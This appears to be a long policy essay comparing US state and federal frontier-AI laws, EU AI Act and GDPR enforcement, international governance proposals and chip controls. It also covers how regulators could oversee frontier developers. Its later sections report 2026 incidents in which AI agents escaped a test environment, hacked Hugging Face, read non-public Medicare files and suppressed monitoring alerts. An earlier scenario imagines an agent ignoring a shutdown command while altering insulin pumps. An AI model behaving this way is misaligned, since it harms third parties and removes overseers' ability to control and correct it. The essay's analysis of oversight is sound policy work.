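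The tech trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them.

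These figures cover every kind of AI law, so they are weak evidence about frontier safety rules. Three states have frontier laws. California's and New York's require similar documents, mostly from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company of that size can afford to file two incident reports. The cost argument is stronger for ordinary AI products, which section 9(b) would mostly leave to the states.

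Fiefia, who sat on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas before Congress adopts them. He signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers against the three-year freeze in the June draft, and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ceiling in the July bill has no expiry date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a Senate draft by Republican Marsha Blackburn would preempt state law only where it conflicts with federal law, which is close to Butler's approach to conflicts.

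State experiments are hardest to defend when the risk is catastrophic, because a failure would also harm people in other states. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But when a company publishes a safety framework for California, people in Utah can read it too, so one strict state can raise standards across the country. People elsewhere then benefit from rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. A federal floor would at least give them a say in the minimum standard.

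Section 9(b) covers only AI developers, so it would not affect California's DNA-screening law. If a DNA supplier can satisfy both that law and the federal screening policy by following the stricter requirement on each point, it will struggle to convince a court that the two conflict.

### How the AI Act divides enforcement

The EU has already set something close to a ceiling on national AI rules. The AI Act prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act does not cover military systems or models built solely for research. Within its scope, the main question is who enforces the common rules.

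The European Commission, through its AI Office, alone enforces the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes it poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

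National authorities enforce most of the rest, including the bans on practices such as social scoring and the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. One product can therefore have two regulators. If a French start-up builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. When the same company makes both, the AI Office can supervise the tool as well.

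Most enforcement by member states has yet to begin. The technical standards that companies need were late, and many governments were slow to name their authorities. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

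The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. European regulators have usually needed much longer than four months for a large technology case, so the EU's experience with data protection is a better guide to how divided enforcement performs.

### Eight years of divided enforcement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Under its lead-authority rule, a company that handles personal data in several countries deals mostly with the regulator where it has its main European base. That regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute by vote.

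The rule spares companies from facing dozens of separate investigations. However, Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of the continent's enforcement depends on one Irish regulator. In *Europe's Enforcement Paralysis* (2021), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The regulator itself reported that by the end of 2021 it had concluded about 60 percent of the cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority. Its count includes many individual complaints that ended in a settlement, so the two figures can both be right. The backlog was worst in the large cases that could change how a company operates.

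One of these began on the day the GDPR took effect, when the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept data processing. The Irish regulator took about 40 months to produce a draft decision, which accepted Meta's main legal argument. The board could not act until it had that draft. Other authorities then objected, and the board overruled the Irish regulator. In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint, the Irish regulator announced fines totalling €390 million.

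The EU adopted a procedural reform in November 2025. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to share a summary of the main issues early, so that other authorities can raise disagreements before the investigation ends. The 27-month maximum would have brought the draft decision on Facebook forward by about a year.

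The AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising the largest models, which avoids the bottleneck that formed at Ireland's regulator under the GDPR. But enforcement then depends on a body that also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of these models come from. The GDPR's record is more worrying for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which again rely on national regulators with very different budgets and expertise.

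### One incident, three reports

Suppose a very large developer sells a model in the United States and the EU. One of the developer's own AI agents, running on the model, ignores a shutdown command and keeps changing the settings on insulin pumps. A patient in California and another in France die before engineers stop it. The incident is reportable under all three texts because a loss of control caused death.

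| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who can punish silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | California's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, up to $1 million per day |
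| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act makes the Act's reporting deadline more precise by giving signatories 10 days to report a death. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American texts also require a warning to law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

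If the developer reported 30 days late, California could fine it $1 million for that violation, while the federal maximum would be $30 million. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the federal reports and could sue. But once the US attorney general sued over a violation, no state could start a case about it, and any existing state case would pause. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore hold up the states by filing a weak lawsuit.

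Suppose thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report this, because it covers any theft of weights. SB 53 covers such a theft only if it results in death or injury. The AI Act's definition also depends on actual harm, although the code of practice asks signatories to report serious security breaches within five days. The federal bill is more protective than California's law on this point, despite setting a ceiling.

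California's SB 53 provides a way to avoid duplicate state and federal reports. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's as well. The AI Act has no such arrangement for American reports, so the developer would still have to report to the EU separately.

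## Linking national rules through treaties, certification and access to chips

No court has the power over the United States and China that the Supreme Court has over California, or the Court of Justice over EU members. A government that finds another country's AI rules too weak has to persuade it to sign a treaty, refuse to trade with it, or threaten it. The five main models for linking national rules rely on these methods to different degrees.

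### A framework convention

A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets out aims, general duties and a schedule of regular meetings. It leaves details, such as specific limits, to national law and to later protocols, which each state can decline to join. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, set no binding emissions targets. The Kyoto Protocol added them for richer countries five years later.

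The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have procedures for identifying and reducing risks, and people must be able to complain if an AI system has seriously affected their rights. Parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

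These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Suppose one state passes a law requiring AI developers to assess risks before releasing a model, while another issues guidance and relies on its existing consumer law. Both could comply with the convention, but developers would have a new legal duty only in the first state.

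Each party must report on its progress within two years of joining. A conference of the parties discusses how well the convention is working, but it cannot fine a government or a company. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it by mid-2025.

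Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a global framework convention on AI, to which states could add protocols as they reached agreement. The traditional alternative is to negotiate a separate treaty for each problem, such as autonomous weapons or extreme risks, with no shared process for adding rules later.

The general promises may never become specific. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope but also sets specific duties, and ways of implementing them, on issues where states already agree. One such issue might be human control of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and China reached an understanding in 2024.

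States tend to agree most easily on duties that require them to give up little. Neither country had announced a plan to let AI launch its missiles. A limit on training runs would require both to give up much more, so it would probably have to wait for a later protocol, which either could refuse to join.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making weak rules expensive for the states that have them. They borrow from the bodies that audit governments' rules on aviation safety, shipping and money laundering. A new International AI Organization would certify each state's regulatory system, while national regulators would continue to inspect companies. This model, *jurisdictional certification*, has four steps:

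1. The organisation writes minimum standards with the help of national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting AI chips to those states.

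The standards might require three kinds of licence: one to train and release a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, one for companies that train above a set amount of computation, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report frontier training runs, so a regulator could learn of an unlicensed project even if the developer did not report it. A small country without experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but the country would impose any penalties itself.

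Trade restrictions usually hurt the country that imposes them too, so each government would rather leave them to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. This makes punishment the default, but it could also make the system fragile. If the United States left, every certified state would have to stop buying American AI products or lose its certificate. Many would presumably demand a weaker rule, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade of this kind.

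The proposal covers only civilian AI, which it defines as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A model that Google trained for the public would therefore count as civilian, even if an army later bought access to it. Three reasons lie behind this choice:

- Private companies do most frontier work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.
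- Arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay rules that governments could adopt sooner.
- Regulators could test monitoring methods on companies before trying to apply them to armed forces.

The main objection is that the great powers share fewer interests in AI than in aviation. Every major country wants planes to land safely, but a rival might use an AI inspection to steal a leading company's methods. Trager and colleagues reply that foreign inspectors would not need to enter the company. An American regulator would examine OpenAI, for instance, and the international organisation would examine the regulator. Some technical knowledge could still leak through the standards themselves, a problem they consider significant but manageable.

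This answer makes it harder to catch a government that protects its own companies. An auditor can check that a regulator has enough staff and has carried out its inspections, but will find it much harder to judge whether those inspections were honest without seeing what the inspectors saw.

Import bans on AI products are also difficult to apply. A customs officer can identify a plane from an uncertified airline, but a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that trade controls would have to develop further to cover it.

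### Access to chips as the incentive

An import ban takes effect only once a company has something to sell. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes acting earlier by controlling the chips a company needs to train models.

Belfield's plan begins with national rules requiring companies to notify their government before a frontier training run. They might later need its approval, as they do for a rocket launch. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check whether states applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards.

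The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three possible suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since the most advanced AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A state could not easily stockpile chips and then abandon the safeguards, because the chips would be out of date within a few years.

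American export controls already use the same bottleneck. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the machines that make them. The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers have cooperated. But access depends on a buyer's relations with Washington, not on its AI rules, so China could not regain access by passing a strict safety law, and a friendly country can buy chips without having any AI law. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, an improved version of the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, a condition unrelated to safety.

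Restricted buyers have also got around the controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or to detect its diversion through a third country. They also cannot, on their own, stop a restricted customer from renting chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones. Writing in 2024, Belfield relied on assessments that few chips were being diverted. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Those 140,000 chips would be enough for four simultaneous training runs at California's threshold, if they were in the right places and not scattered among many buyers.

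To improve tracking, Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording its owners in a registry. The registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It would show who was supposed to have each chip, but inspectors would also need to know what the owner was doing with it.

The tools for this are at different stages of development. Cloud companies already keep billing records that reveal large jobs. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that securely count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips, and that wide use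 would take another four years. Over those five and a half to eight years, chip production could spread to more countries and weaken the suppliers' control.

Belfield expects critics to say the agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. He replies that the export controls already create such a division and are likely to continue, while the agreement would at least set out how excluded states could qualify.

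That reply is persuasive only if the United States would supply a rival that met the conditions. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. If China had no realistic chance of qualifying, it would have strong reason to build its own chip industry and little reason to change its AI rules.

### A ban with inspectors

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping frontier AI development, which the other models would let continue under supervision. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and they want to delay it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how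 to make it safe.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. All council members would have to agree to each new decision. A separate technical body would track chips and arrange inspections. In an emergency, its director could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

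The draft sets these initial limits for training a new model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |

The ban therefore begins at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

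Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility, though they could still use it remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run would be very slow for a group that stayed below the limit. Members could sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.

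The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods weaken limits on computation. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

States could bring their chips under monitoring in stages. One version would give them 10 days to declare data centres equal in performance to more than 100,000 H100 chips, and another 30 days to declare those equal to more than 10,000. Staging would let inspectors build up their capacity gradually, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

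A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection of a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, the member would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council could then demand that the member give up its AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

If these measures failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members could also take these actions against states outside the agreement. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

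Because a challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and encouraging them to use their own intelligence services. But if either country suspected the other of cheating and could not get an inspection, its main options would be sanctions, withdrawal or force.

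Of the plan's provisions, governments are least likely to accept the use of force against non-members, which have not agreed to any of these limits. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The draft relies on a right to act pre-emptively, which many governments and lawyers reject.

Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. Their argument depends heavily on that estimate. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in ten thousand could reasonably worry more about a war over a data centre.

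### From two countries to many

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign their agreement, so they also describe how states might reach it gradually. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, such as a pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. At this stage, they would also start tracking AI chips and research and sharing some of that information. Next, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before very large training runs. After testing inspection methods on each other, they could invite more countries to join and turn the arrangement into a treaty.

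The two countries have taken one of these steps. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that they would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel is useful in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel alone does not oblige either government to disclose a training run or admit an inspector. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" two months later suggests that his administration would also resist extending the arrangement to a worldwide body.

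Gradual progress may be too slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but states did not agree on its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other states could also use a long negotiation to buy chips or build hidden data centres.

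States can begin by regulating what they can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal because these were difficult to detect. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest data centres. Trager and colleagues also recommend considering a small group of founding states, partly because the risk of being left out of a narrow agreement might lead larger countries to join a broad one.

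### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a company in a state that has joined none of these arrangements plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on about 30,000 H100s. Foreign governments would have a good chance of noticing the data centre under any of the five models because, according to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. The models differ more in what those governments could do next.

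| Model | Who finds out | Who may act | Why the state might join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Governments, through the press or their own intelligence | Each government under its own laws | To help write later protocols |
| Jurisdictional certification | Regulators in certified states, if the company rents or buys chips there | Certified states, by refusing its products and orders | To sell in their markets |
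| Conditional access to chips | Supplier states, when the company orders chips | Supplier states, by refusing the order | To buy new chips |
| Prohibition with inspection | Intelligence services and whistleblowers, who report to the coalition | Any member, through sanctions and eventually force | To use chips under supervision and avoid attack |
| Staged growth, at its present bilateral step | The United States or China, which may tell the other | Either country, through its own sanctions or export controls | Little reason until other states can join |

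If the company still has to buy its chips, supplier states can prevent the training run by refusing the order. Certified states can also act early if the company wants to rent a data centre on their territory. Their import ban comes later, and it would matter much less to a company building the model for its own country's army than to one hoping to sell it abroad.

If the company already owns the chips, a supply agreement cannot stop this training run and can only make the next one harder. Certification could still reduce the company's profits. Only the prohibition includes a claimed right to stop the training by force, and a coalition would have to weigh the use of force against the risk of starting a war.

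The size of the non-member matters even more. A small country that imports all its advanced chips would be vulnerable to either kind of trade pressure. China makes some of its own AI chips and is too important a market for most countries to give up, so the same pressure would achieve less and cost members more. Scher and colleagues therefore treat American and Chinese membership as essential from the start. Belfield's plan could start sooner because it needs only the United States and a few allies, but it might leave out China, which has the second-strongest AI industry.

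## Covering large AI companies

Every model for linking national rules relies on national regulators to control the companies that train frontier AI. Only a few companies do this, and their offices, data centres and revenue are hard to hide. Regulators have a much harder time seeing what the companies do inside those data centres.

Two incidents in 2026 show the difficulty. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment when AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In June, another OpenAI agent had read non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

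### What only the company knows

The Australian government learned of the June incident in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

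A legal deadline would have removed only part of this delay, because such deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Australia would have known 26 or 14 days sooner.

Outsiders have found some activity by OpenAI's agents that the company missed or did not announce. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany traced suspicious activity by the agents back to 13 May, almost two months before the main breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but it acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits that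 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made to a German wiki for software developers. The European Commission then confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Anthropic, for example, found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, but only after it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted this review.

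A regulator therefore needs companies to look for incidents as well as report them, and penalties can discourage looking. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that finding fewer incidents leaves less evidence to be used against them. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Penalizing companies more heavily for concealing an incident than for having one would serve the same purpose.

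The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed confidential channels.

### Models at work before release

Neither incident involved a customer. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Many legal duties, however, begin when a company releases a model.

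California's SB 53 covers some internal use of AI models. A developer has to publish its report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. But according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer's safety framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. It does these assessments itself, so they will miss any danger it has not thought to look for.

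Whether the EU's AI Act covers the 2026 incidents is disputed. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and some legal experts conclude that it does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which he says happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would apply only after containment had failed, so regulators could punish the company for an escape but could not require a secure test environment beforehand.

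One reason to treat testing leniently is that a company can learn whether a model is dangerous only by running it, and requiring approval before every test could make tests rarer. Lawmakers could instead regulate containment, for example by requiring developers to cut off internet access, keep independent logs and have a person monitor each run and be able to stop it. Australia's planned rules come close to this, since they would require security controls at every stage of development.

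### Who could act against OpenAI

By early December 2026, authorities on three continents had responded to the two incidents, but they had very different powers.

| Authority | Main source of power | Response |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | General law on unfair business practices and public nuisance | Investigated, served a subpoena and sued |
| A coalition of 15 US states | Their own state laws | Demanded answers from OpenAI |
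| European Commission | AI Act, if it covers escapes from testing | Requested information |
| Australian government | No law specific to frontier AI | Complained to OpenAI, reviewed the incident and announced new laws |

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 1 October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, the legal term for a condition that endangers the community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

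Bonta is relying on laws that apply to any business, although California has a statute for frontier AI, SB 53. That statute may not fit the case. It treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was physically harmed at Hugging Face. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

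The attorney general also has leverage over OpenAI that he would lack over most companies. OpenAI needed his approval to restructure in 2025 and signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A regulator could not count on such an agreement with Google or Meta.

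Private parties can also sue. In September a plaintiff asked a judge to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, in a suit that the company calls meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would make such suits easier by making developers liable for hacking by AI agents.

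The Commission has moved more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it before announcing their incidents in July, days before it gained the power to fine them. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, and on 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. It can open an investigation next, but as of 6 November it had not announced any breach of the Act or any penalty.

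Australia was the victim of the June incident but had the least power to respond. In December 2025 it had dropped a plan for mandatory AI guardrails, which left it with an AI Safety Institute that could only advise (IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. Hacking offences generally require a person to intend the unauthorised access, and possibly nobody did. The federal police said they did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. But the government could have reported one, so the legal gap is probably the better explanation.

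The consequences were mostly political. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's chief strategy officer apologised before a parliamentary committee. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations of models and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The offence would remove the need to prove that anyone intended the hack.

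These are still proposals. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian government has not published a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for which companies would be covered. The duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, so they would be most effective against companies that value their Australian customers. For now, a court order in San Francisco might protect Australian websites from OpenAI's agents better than anything Australia can do itself.

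### Fines and revenue

The Commission can fine a large provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. To take an illustrative figure, a company with revenue of $70 billion a year would face a maximum fine of

0.03 × $70 billion = $2.1 billion.

If the company expects a one-in-ten chance of being fined the maximum, its expected penalty is $210 million, or about one day's revenue.

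If skipping a safety test lets the company release a model a month early, and the model earns $10 billion a year, the extra month brings in about $830 million. Even if half of that goes on costs, the company gains about twice as much as it expects to lose. The maximum fine might also be lower, because the Act bases it on turnover from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company would have earned much less.

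The fine is still some deterrent. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission false or incomplete information, which is easier to prove than an inadequate safety test. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing the European market for a few months could cost far more than $2.1 billion.

California's civil penalties are tiny in comparison. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He refers to 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 at one violation each. A court might count violations differently, but even a penalty for each of the about 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed would total $44 million, about a fifth of a day's revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year. The court order Bonta wants, which would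 require better monitoring and secure test environments, therefore matters much more than the penalties.

### Ways to see inside a company

Regulators have five main tools for finding out what a developer is doing.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | What the company promises to test and how it will respond to danger | California, and New York from January 2027 |
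| Incident report | Failures that the company has noticed | California and the European Commission, when an event meets the legal definition |
| Independent audit | Whether the company follows its procedures and whether they work | The federal government, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act |
| Evaluator inside the company | How staff use and monitor unreleased models | Usually nobody, since access depends on the company's consent |
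| Licence | Whatever the regulator demands before giving permission | Neither California nor the EU requires one for frontier models |

A company can publish a framework with little effort, and outsiders can then hold the company to it. California can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework, and Bonta alleges in his suit that OpenAI's public promises about security are deceptive. But a developer that expects to be sued over its promises may make them vaguer.

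A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical. State legislator Doug Fiefia says Utah legislators are trying to solve this problem without expanding the government (Keith). Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA objects that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and he suggests using criteria from established standards bodies. Without shared criteria, two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions, with no way to tell which was right.

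Annual audits would also be slow. If one had taken place in May 2026, the next would have come ten months after the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator based at the company could read logs and question engineers during a test. But even a large team could not read billions of runs, so it would have to rely on the company's monitoring software, which OpenAI's agents sometimes managed to disable. And if the evaluators' contract lets them report only to management, a government will learn nothing from their work.

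The Commission can issue a binding request for documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself rather than rely on the company's evaluators, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. This power depends on having staff who can test a frontier model as well as its developer can. Governments may struggle to hire them because AI companies pay much more.

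Licences put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator can withhold permission without first finding a problem, and the company has a strong incentive to provide information quickly. Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for release and licences for development. A release licence alone would not have covered either of the 2026 incidents. A development licence could have required OpenAI to show that its test environments were secure, but it would also let the regulator delay a company's research.

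### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
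3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

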